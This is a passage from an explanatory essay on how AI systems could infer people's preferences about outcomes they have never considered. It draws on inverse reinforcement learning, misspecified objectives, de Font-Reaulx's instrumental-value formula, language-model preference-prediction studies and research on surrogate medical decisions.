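The first case is ignorance. Suppose the short route had been leaking poison into the river all along and the man did not know. The feature did vary between his options, but people choose by what they believe, so the softmax rule should use the value of $f_2$ he expected. He expected a clean river either way, so $w_2$ cancels as before. But a system may wrongly assume he knew. Someone who minded the driving, cared about the river and knew about the leak would take the short route about one morning in 3,000. A system that assumed he knew would therefore need to see him take it only once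 to lower the probability that he cares from 50% to below 0.1%. It would then be almost certain that he does not care, even if he does. A shopping assistant could make the same error about a buyer who picks boots with shallow lugs because she has never heard of lug depth.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a method that allows for such ignorance. Given an agent's walk through a small grid of streets to a place to eat, a program calculates how probable that walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses. In one case, the Noodle Shop is closed, and the agent takes a long way round and ends up at the Vegetarian Cafe. If the agent believed the Noodle Shop was open, the walk is most probable for someone who loves noodles and was heading there. If the agent didn't believe it was open, the walk is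 equally probable however much they love noodles, so the utility of noodles drops out of the calculation.

To see whether people reason this way, the researchers showed the walk to 40 people, told them nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge, and asked them to explain it. One wrote that the man had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. Another 31 people saw an agent pass up a nearby donut shop for a more distant branch, and some supposed that he didn't know about the closer one. For both walks, the program's three best explanations were the same as the participants', and false beliefs rated above a struggle with temptation in both sets of ratings. This is good evidence that the program's explanations of behaviour are much like people's, but weaker evidence that either are right, because the agents had no real tastes to compare them with.

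If the man doesn't know about the leak, we can tell him and see which way he drives the next day. A feature missing from the system's model is harder to correct. If the model contains only travel time, it has no $w_2$ and no prior over $w_2$, so there is no broad distribution to show uncertainty. The model may also predict the man's commute perfectly, so its designers see no errors that would reveal the problem.

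If the missing feature did influence him, the model will attribute its effect to another feature. A model that includes scenery but not toads may attribute his detour to a love of scenery. Adding the missing feature would fix that mistake. Adding a feature that none of his choices affected, such as the river, only lets the system represent uncertainty about that feature's weight, and the designers still need a prior for it.

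### Optimizing an objective with something left out

A missing feature may do no harm while the system only predicts what the man will do, but it becomes a problem when the system acts for him. AI safety researchers had long warned that a powerful system would sacrifice whatever its objective omitted, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalised the warning in theorems.

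In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it without stopping. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective mentions.

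Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to optimize only the first two, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the system optimizes.

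To show that the person ends up worse off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two assumptions beyond the theorem about lowest levels. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example that shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of it and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each, because there was little beauty to lose. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes every utility function with a worst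 possible value, although optimising a partial objective can do harm under those too.

These results apply to the river because a weight of zero has the same effect on what a system does as leaving the feature out. A system that shrinks its estimates of untested weights to zero therefore has an incomplete objective, even if its designers included the river. The harm also depends on a real trade-off, since ignoring the river would have done no harm if the new road had not crossed the pipe.

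Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for the person. But it would have to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has told it about. Alternatively, the person could revise the objective regularly. This works in the model as long as the robot is not wasteful and changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up, but somebody would have to notice the damage to the river before the fish died.

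An objective can also fail if it includes everything a person cares about but trades those things off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives. In its example, a system runs a restaurant with an objective that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some objectives of this kind, the best outcome is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues note that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Still, the car has to infer both that the man cares about the river and whether it is worth more than ten minutes to him.

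### Preferences and irrationality

Everything so far has assumed that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

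Behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A man who always takes the short route may want a short drive and be good at getting it. He may also want a long drive and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and simply drive that way. The same problem arises with the softmax rule, where the probability of an option is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$ and $\alpha$ measures how consistently a person follows their utilities. Reversing the signs of both $\alpha$ and every weight in $U$ leaves each probability unchanged.

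Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third stories, perverse as they seem. This is the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, a planner that does the opposite of what its reward function recommends, paired with the opposite reward function, is about as simple as the sensible explanation. The story in which the man wants nothing is probably simpler still, because a realistic account of a person has to include many facts about their biases, such as how far an irrelevant number will shift what they offer for a box of chocolates. This last argument is informal, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

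More observation would in principle show whether the man cares about the river, because he would have to choose once the new road opened. But it would not show whether he was pursuing his preferences or acting against them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

The result also matters for the linked prior, which let the system infer concern for the river from concern for toads. If the system wrongly assumed that the man chooses what he wants least, it would conclude from his detours that he wanted to run toads over, and the link would then lower its probability that he wanted the river clean. So an inference about an unconsidered outcome depends on both the link and an assumption about how people choose.

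People often agree about what others want. Nobody seriously thinks that commuters are trying to be late, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement to show that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and would like to build a minimal set of them into machines. Evans and colleagues had already tried something similar for one weakness, the pull of an immediate reward. They showed 50 people an agent who ate at the Donut Store twice and at the Vegetarian Cafe once, on routes that suggested he was trying to avoid temptation. Their program gave a probability of 59% that he preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so the participants' answers are hard to distinguish from an even split, but a program that ignored temptation would have inferred that he preferred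 donuts.

Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the field's standard models of how people choose are well known to be wrong in most applications.

### From a nuisance to a measurable gap

Researchers have known since the earliest papers on inverse reinforcement learning that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann credit *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with separating a harmless ambiguity from a more serious one. The harmless ambiguity exists because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The more serious one arises because the observer has seen the person in too few situations, and the solution is to observe them in more.

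The man's behaviour doesn't show what he wants for the river because he has been observed in too few situations. The missing experiment is to let him drive while the new road is open, but that might poison the river. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets such obstacles aside by imagining that researchers could put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. In principle, the researchers could then vary every feature of the situation. A commenter objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so the experiment would change what it was meant to measure. The author suggested adding to the person's real memories instead of replacing them, but conceded that if experience shapes values that much, the search for a person's one true utility function may be hopeless.

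Economists studying how people choose over time found the same limits, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) brings the two fields' results together. Even with perfect data on an expert, an observer can recover the reward function only up to a potential, which is a score attached to each situation. The person in effect receives the score on entering a situation and gives it back on leaving, so it never affects which action is best. The river's contribution to the man's utility is similar but simpler, because it is the same whatever he does.

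Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. They call the reward functions that fit the evidence the feasible set. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the action whose worst possible loss across the set is smallest. That loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task.

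Suppose the car knows that $w_1$ is 2 and that $w_2$ lies somewhere between 0 and 10. The man's past behaviour is all the car needs to choose between the two clean routes, since the short route is best for every value of $w_2$ and its worst possible loss is therefore zero. Once the new road opens, the man could lose at most 2 units of utility if the car stays on the short route and he turns out not to care about the river. He could lose 8 if the car takes the new road, so it should stay on the short route.

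The car still needs limits on what $w_2$ could be, even though this rule uses no probabilities and so seems to need no prior. If the car lets $w_2$ range from −10 to 10, allowing that the man may want the river poisoned as badly as others want it clean, the worst possible loss from the short route rises to 12. The loss from the new road is still at most 8, so the same cautious rule now sends the car over the pipe. The car would plainly be right to rule out the negative values, but it can't do so from the man's driving.

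## Deriving unconsidered desires from known ones

A self-driving car might learn from a man's other desires whether he would mind a poisoned river, though it can't learn this from his commute. If he fishes in the river, he has a reason to want it clean. De Font-Reaulx proposes that systems reason this way in general. He argues that people value most outcomes for what they lead to, so a system that knows someone's more basic values and what they believe about the world could calculate how they would value an outcome they have never considered.

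### Miriam's flu vaccination

His main example is a woman called Miriam, who doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine would help her avoid it. Anyone who knows both facts can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get a flu shot. Conversely, someone who sees her getting a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu.

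Explanations like these eventually end. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. The man values the absence of pain intrinsically (for its own sake) and values exercise and health instrumentally (for what they lead to).

Inferring an end from a means is riskier than inferring a means from an end. Miriam may have had the flu shot only because her employer insists on it. Her reason matters when the system has to predict her attitude to something new, such as a nasal spray that prevents flu better than the injection. If she wants to avoid the flu, she will probably welcome the spray, even if she has never heard of it. If she only wants to satisfy her employer, she won't care about the spray unless the employer accepts it.

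De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this picture of values, because many studies explain motivation by the mind calculating expected value in a common currency. These studies show how people evaluate the options in front of them, but give less reason to think that Miriam has already evaluated a spray she has never heard of. The proposal doesn't require her to have done so, as long as she would reach the predicted evaluation on hearing of it.

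### The formula

For any outcome $o$, de Font-Reaulx gives the value a person places on it as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $V(o)$ is the total value of $o$ to the person, and $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value. The outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are those that $o$ would make more or less likely, according to the person's own model of the world. The impact of $o$ on any one of them is

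$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $P(x \mid o)$ is the probability the person would give to $x$ if $o$ happened. The first bracket is the expected value, as far as $x$ is concerned, if $o$ happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. A little algebra simplifies this to

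$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big] \times \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

which is how much $x$ matters multiplied by how much difference $o$ makes to its probability.

Suppose having the flu is worth −50 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −50 × (0.08 − 0.20) = +6 to her. If she knew she was already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk and would be worth nothing to her, although she would dislike the flu just as much.

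The probabilities have to describe what $o$ causes, which may differ from what it is a sign of. A scorpion in the bedroom may be a sign of gaps under the doors, and those gaps also let in mosquitoes. Using ordinary conditional probabilities would therefore count mosquito bites among the scorpion's effects. De Font-Reaulx avoids this by replacing $o$ with $do(o)$, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The probabilities then describe what would happen if someone put a scorpion in the room and left the doors as they were.

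### The scorpion and the enthusiast

Let a sting be worth −100 to a woman and no sting worth 0. She believes that the chance of a sting tonight is 0.10 with a scorpion in her bedroom and 0 without one, and a scorpion has no intrinsic value for her, so $r(o) = 0$. Then

$$V(o) = 0 + \big[(-100)(0.10) + (0)(0.90)\big] - \big[(-100)(0) + (0)(1)\big] = -10$$

The calculation needs only her aversion to stings and her belief that scorpions cause them, not information about how she behaves around scorpions. A system could learn about the aversion and the belief from things she has said and done.

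An enthusiast might feel the same way about stings and agree about the risk, but like scorpions so much that having one in the room is worth +15 to him apart from its effects. For him, $V(o) = 15 - 10 = +5$, so he would welcome it. The formula gives the right answer for both people only because we supplied the right value of $r(o)$ for each. A system that assumed $r(o) = 0$ for everyone would remove the enthusiast's scorpion, and it could not detect the mistake from the formula alone.

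The system can still infer something about the enthusiast without knowing $r(o)$. Suppose that keeping the scorpion in a glass tank would lower the chance of a sting to 0.01 and that he enjoys its company just as much through the glass. A scorpion in the tank is then worth 9 points more to him than a loose one, because $r(o)$ appears in both totals and cancels. So the method is more reliable for choosing between two versions of an outcome than for deciding whether a person wants the outcome at all.

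The formula can also count the same harm twice. Suppose the −100 for a sting consists of −60 for the pain and −40 for a one-in-two chance of a hospital stay worth −80. If the system also lists the hospital stay as a separate consequence of the scorpion, it adds 0.05 × −80 = −4 and arrives at −14. This happens because Impact uses the total value of each consequence, which already includes whatever that consequence leads to. One fix is to multiply each change in probability by intrinsic value alone, which gives 0.10 × −60 plus 0.05 × −80, or −10 again.

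Even then, adding up the values of consequences works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others. The value of a left shoe depends on having the right one, and many more important things probably depend on each other in the same way.

### What a utility function leaves out

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected this kind of inference because of how they represent values. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which shows what a person prefers and, in some versions, by how much. It can't show that Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work against the virus going round, she will lose interest in it, but a system that had stored only "vaccinated: +6" would still try to book her an appointment.

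De Font-Reaulx also argues that inverse reinforcement learning conflates reward with value. In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is the immediate score for being in it, while its value is the total reward the learner can expect from then on. He thinks human motivation works similarly. Some basic process evaluates experiences as good or bad, and people then estimate what an outcome is worth by predicting its effects. Their choices reveal these estimates. A program that treats the estimates as rewards will conclude that Miriam finds getting vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it will have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

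The complaint about utility functions is right about a bare list of numbers, but expected utility theory also uses probabilities. A system that stored how much Miriam dislikes the flu and what she believes about the vaccine could calculate the value of being vaccinated, and recalculate it if the vaccine stopped working. It would lose the reasons for that value only if it kept the result and discarded the calculation. De Font-Reaulx himself says that Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory, a standard version of expected utility theory, can represent Miriam's values.

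Utilities can also represent motives directly. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how people learn what others value and applies the model to social preferences in games with payoffs. It argues that richer utility functions are worth their extra parameters, and that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself. That would answer part of the complaint, but a motive such as concern for another player is an end, and the model would still need beliefs about cause and effect to determine what serves that end.

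Whether inverse reinforcement learning makes the mistake depends on how the situation is modeled. If the model includes catching the flu as a later state, and how the vaccine changes the chance of catching it, the program can assign the reward to staying well and treat vaccination as a means. If the model ends when Miriam leaves the clinic, the program can only assign the reward to the vaccination. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. He wants researchers to build such world models into their inverse methods, and knew of no Bayesian version that included a hierarchy of values.

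A better model would still leave some ambiguity about why Miriam goes to the clinic, because choices determine a reward function only up to a potential. Adding a reward that she receives when she is vaccinated and gives back when her protection lapses would not change the predicted behaviour. Asking her why she goes may be simpler than inferring it from her choices.

The critique seems to have drawn no published reply, but others have made related complaints. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions can't adequately represent human preferences, partly because some values are incommensurable (no common scale measures them). This objection also applies to de Font-Reaulx, whose formula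 explains why Miriam values the vaccine but still puts the flu, stings and the joy of scorpions on one scale.

### Whose beliefs to use

The formula uses the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, for example, underestimates the harm of his habit. Suppose smoking is worth +10 to him for its own sake and a serious illness is worth −100. If he believes that it raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, smoking's total value to him is 10 − 1 = +9. If the true increase is 30 points, the formula with the true probability gives 10 − 30 = −20.

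The +9 predicts what he wants and what he will do if someone offers him a cigarette. The −20 estimates what he would want if he knew the facts, and philosophers disagree about how much authority such idealized preferences have. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which preference a system should serve. Still, a system that stores intrinsic values and beliefs separately can calculate both numbers and detect that they conflict, unlike one that stores only the +9.

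Sometimes the person has no relevant belief. The hiking-boot buyer who has never heard of lug depth has no estimate of how likely deep lugs are to give good grip, so the formula lacks an input. A system could use the true probability, since she does want grip, but it should then record the result as a merely counterfactual desire.

Replacing a person's beliefs with accurate ones can also require more than changing a few probabilities. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, treats human values as a function of variables in people's own models of the world, including some that they never observe directly. A woman might drink juice for a week to rid her body of "toxins", for example, but a physiologist's model may contain nothing that matches what she means by the word. The system could interpret her desire as a desire to be healthy, but correcting her probabilities would not produce that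 interpretation.

### Implications, long chains and final ends

People don't always accept what their values imply. The woman who fears stings would be slightly safer if her landlord sealed her bedroom windows for the summer, so a system that considered only stings would infer that she wants this. She objects because she likes fresh air. Here, her objection corrects the inference by supplying a consequence the system had left out.

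A harder case is a man who says he cares about strangers' lives as much as his own comfort, believes that giving away his savings would save several strangers, and doesn't want to do it. He may care less about strangers than he says, or he may be failing to want what his values imply. We can't tell which from the formula. But de Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome by how the person would judge it on encountering it, so if the man still refuses after thinking it over, his refusal should count against the derivation.

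Software designers have tried to prevent such overreach with rules. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) asks a language model to deduce new preferences from two or more known ones whose underlying reasons are closely related. For example, if someone strongly prefers bullet points in work emails, the model can reasonably infer that a structured outline would suit a summary of their project meeting. It would go too far if it decided that they are impatient and was therefore blunt with them in casual chat. The rule makes wild inferences less likely, but the model can still find a plausible reason for two preferences that isn't the person's actual reason.

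Errors also accumulate as chains get longer. If each step is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs five steps is 59% likely to be right, and one that needs ten is only 35% likely. Overestimates multiply too, so a system that overestimates each of three successive probabilities by a factor of two will overestimate the final effect by a factor of eight.

The scorpion case avoids this because its chain is short. Catastrophes avoid it because several chains can support the same conclusion. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could easily infer how people feel about an unprecedented catastrophe, because the catastrophe would badly damage so much that they care about. If five independent chains each have a 59% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 99%. This works only if there is no strong consideration on the other side.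 A new technology that would cure some diseases and put many people out of work could require equally long chains, some favouring it and others opposing it.

The formula helps least when people value an outcome for its own sake. A woman who has liked every cat she has met wants to meet an unfamiliar kind for its own sake, so almost all of the value of meeting one is $r(o)$, which the formula takes as given. A man may want a remote lake to survive even if he will never visit it, and again there is no effect to calculate. De Font-Reaulx includes Liverpool scoring a goal among the things people value, and a love of Liverpool would be hard to derive from anything more basic.

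A system could estimate $r(o)$ from features instead. If the woman has enjoyed soft fur and playfulness in other cats, the system can add up the weights of the features the new cat shares with them. This still infers a new value from known ones, but it relies on resemblance rather than cause and effect. The system has to know which resemblances matter to her, and the causal formula does not help with that.

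### Predicting attitudes from values and reasons

To use the proposal, a system has to infer a person's values from evidence and then work out what they imply about something new. Language models seem to be worse at the first step. In tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, nine models usually followed a superficial trait instead of a moral value. Human participants who were told which value a user favoured predicted that the user would choose the option that fitted it in 91% of 200 trials. Language models were also highly accurate at matching options to values when told which values were involved. But when they had to infer the value from the user's choices, explicitly telling them to generalise it only raised how often they followed it from 30% to 33%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

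Models can extract useful values from richer evidence. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used the description to predict ratings that the first had not seen. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments, the descriptions kept over 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings. They also predicted ratings better than demographic facts did on every dataset that allowed the comparison, except the one on political opinions. However, the new ratings came from the same task as the old ones, and predicting whether someone will find another comment hateful is easier than predicting whether they would mind losing a lake.

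Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, covered a wider range of subjects. They had nine small language models predict the positions of 5,775 users of a debating website from each user's earlier positions, on anything from God to chess. The score averages performance on "agree" and "disagree", and guessing scores about 50. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographic facts, 56.5 with the user's earlier positions and 57.8 with both. A person's earlier opinions therefore help predict new ones, but on their own they raised the average score by only six points.

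People's stated reasons should help more, since they show how one attitude depends on another. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) sketches a system that represents a person's reasons as a causal network and changes part of it. In its example, making surveillance more transparent lowers the probability that the person worries about privacy from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. The example illustrates the calculation but does not show whether a real person's views would change this much.

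*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could predict real people's reasoning. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and asked them to explain their views. The models then had to predict, for example, whether greater reliability would make a person more favourable to surveillance cameras. GPT-4o was right 74.7% of the time when it had the person's interview on that topic, and 58.5% when it had only demographic facts. Always giving the most common answer scored 65.8%. People who answered the questions again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 84.8% of the time, though this figure comes from only 13 people.

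The interview helped only on its own topic. When GPT-4o used a person's interview on one topic to predict their views on another, its accuracy fell to 58.6%, about the same as with demographic facts alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and don't capture how the person reasons. Their published example supports this. The question is about reliability, and the interview already includes the remark that people will oppose a system they can't trust, so the answer requires very little inference.

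They also asked people how their opinions would change under hypothetical circumstances, such as cameras keeping footage for only two days. GPT-4o's predictions were close enough to count as correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for guessing the most common answer and 85.7% for people repeating the test. On healthcare, it was right only 49% of the time about whether an opinion would change, but 89% of the time when it had to say which way an opinion would move. A system with this weakness would tend to miss desires that appear only when circumstances change, such as the aversion to the scorpion.

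Giving a model more information about a person may not help if it can't tell which parts matter. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) measured how much people cared about each of 19 values, such as security and tradition. For each request for advice, their system multiplied the person's score on each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and kept the two values with the highest results. Across 152 value profiles, advice based on these two values fitted the person's priorities better than advice from a model that saw the whole profile. The experiment measured which values the advice expressed, but did not test whether the advice predicted what the person would choose.

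The broadest test used digital twins, language models that imitate particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the humans and the twins, measuring 164 outcomes on topics from privacy to luxury goods. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was only 0.20. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got a correlation as high as 0.59 with twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey. But their 183 test questions came from the same survey, which covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, so a person's other answers were probably more useful for predicting the test answers.

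The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses and on which random answers score 0.629. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and political party, scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The 500 answers helped the twins tell people apart, since the correlation was lower, at 0.145, with only demographic facts. But most of the twins' accuracy came from predicting how people in general tend to answer.

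## Evidence from other people and from the state of the world

A car choosing between the old road and the one over the pipe needs a starting probability that its passenger cares about the river. It can't get one from his commute, but it might get one from other people's choices. If 90 out of 100 drivers who knew about a fragile pipe stayed off the road above it, the car could start from 90% for a passenger it has never carried before, and it would keep to the old road.

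### How a hierarchical prior works

A hierarchical prior describes people at two levels. The upper level describes the population's average attitude and how much people differ from it. The lower level describes the individual, whom the system treats as one draw from that population. The system learns the upper level from many people, uses it as a starting estimate for someone new, and adjusts that estimate as evidence about the person comes in.

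Suppose, for illustration, that people sometimes have to choose between a quick option and one that keeps a pond, canal or river clean, and that each person has their own rate of choosing the clean option. The rates average 80% across the population, but about one person in sixteen chooses the clean option less than half the time. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, here $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. If someone has chosen the clean option $k$ times out of $n$, the probability that they will choose it next time is

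$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

The population therefore counts for as much as five earlier choices by the person, four of them for clean water. For a man with no record, the system estimates an 80% chance that he would choose clean water. If he has faced five such choices about ponds and canals and taken the quick option every time, the estimate falls to 4/10, or 40%. The system uses the same estimate for the river, which he has never considered, because it assumes that he feels about rivers as he does about ponds. This assumption is another linked prior, but now the system can check the link by seeing whether other people who neglect ponds also neglect rivers.

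The more people differ, the more five choices should move the estimate. If $a$ were 40 and $b$ were 10, the average would still be 80%, but nearly everyone would be close to it. The same five choices would then lower the estimate only to 40/55, or 73%.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, measured how much knowing some of a person's choices helps to predict others. They created 605 synthetic patients, drawing each one's preferences from a distribution that an earlier study had estimated from real patients. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would wait for them. The language model GPT-4 predicted a further choice correctly 75.5% of the time when given one of the patient's choices, and 80.0% when given five. The same team's *Can Large Language Models Predict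 Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 synthetic cancer patients and treatments that differed in four ways, including cost. There, GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time with five examples and 64% with ten, and further examples hardly helped. Real people may be harder to predict than either group, because a formula generated the synthetic patients' choices.

Language models may also fail to use the information in a person's record. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but this barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. The examples did contain enough information to tell people apart, since a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 82% right when it had to name one patient, and 76% when indecision was also a possible answer.

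### Outcomes without a precedent

De Font-Reaulx accepts that data about other people can predict what someone wants in some domains. Spotify, for example, can use the listening habits of people with similar tastes to predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard. But he doubts that the method will work for everything people care about, because it needs a lot of data and many situations are too personal for other people's reactions to be a reliable guide. People with high incomes may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but a correlation like that can't show how a particular woman would feel if her brother sold their late mother's piano. And if an outcome has never happened to anyone, there are no reactions to learn from.

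This is a good objection to a system that can only look up how other people reacted to the same outcome. But whether an outcome has a precedent depends on how we describe it. Perhaps no city has lost its water supply to a malfunctioning AI system, but cities have lost their water supplies to droughts and wars, and their residents hated it. A system can learn from those cases if it has some basis for inferring that people care more about losing water than about what caused the loss.

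De Font-Reaulx's own method also needs evidence from other people. To infer that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, de Font-Reaulx has to assume that the cousin values health and bodily integrity. That assumption must come from what people are generally like, even if nobody has ever recorded how they feel about scorpions.

His point about personal circumstances is harder to answer. Population data might show that people often care about a dead parent's possessions, but whether this woman wants the piano depends on her memories of it and perhaps on an old quarrel with her brother. Precedents can also conflict. A drug that let people live to 150 would resemble both cures, which people welcome, and long frailty, which many dread. In both cases, the system can still start from population data, but its initial distribution should be wide because its best guess will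 often be wrong.

### Patients who can't say what they want

Hospitals face this problem every day. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is still in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no advance directive, a record of what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted, and at 26 she may never have thought about it.

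In many countries, the person who decides for such a patient, known as a surrogate, is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and the claim is that the right choice is the one she would have made. The question doesn't distinguish a latent desire from a merely counterfactual one. S may have had firm views about dignity and dependence that settle the matter, or she might have formed a view only if somebody had explained the options.

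Researchers can't check a surrogate's answer with a patient in a coma, so they study patients who are still well enough to answer. They describe a situation, such as a stroke that leaves the patient unconscious and on a breathing machine, and ask the patient whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

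The finding about discussion is less secure than the overall figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients who might lose their mental abilities, includes two small studies with contrary results. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. Agreement rates in the review ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

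Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared the predictions of surrogates, such as spouses and children, with those of a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule, based on surveys of what Americans in general want, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% cited earlier, probably because these scenarios were easier.

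However, surrogates may not always be trying to predict what the patient would want. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,965 people read descriptions of seriously ill patients and recommended what a surrogate should choose. When a patient's advance directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it 41.0% of the time if the patient had dementia and 66.3% of the time if the patient did not. The participants had been told what the patient wanted, so their recommendations must partly reflect their own views about when life is worth prolonging. Most of them were not deciding for a relative, but relatives may do the same.

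Patients also change their minds about end-of-life care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of the research that found about 30% of them do so in ways that are hard to foresee. Even a perfect prediction of what someone said last year would therefore sometimes be wrong about what they want now.

### Preference predictors and autonomy

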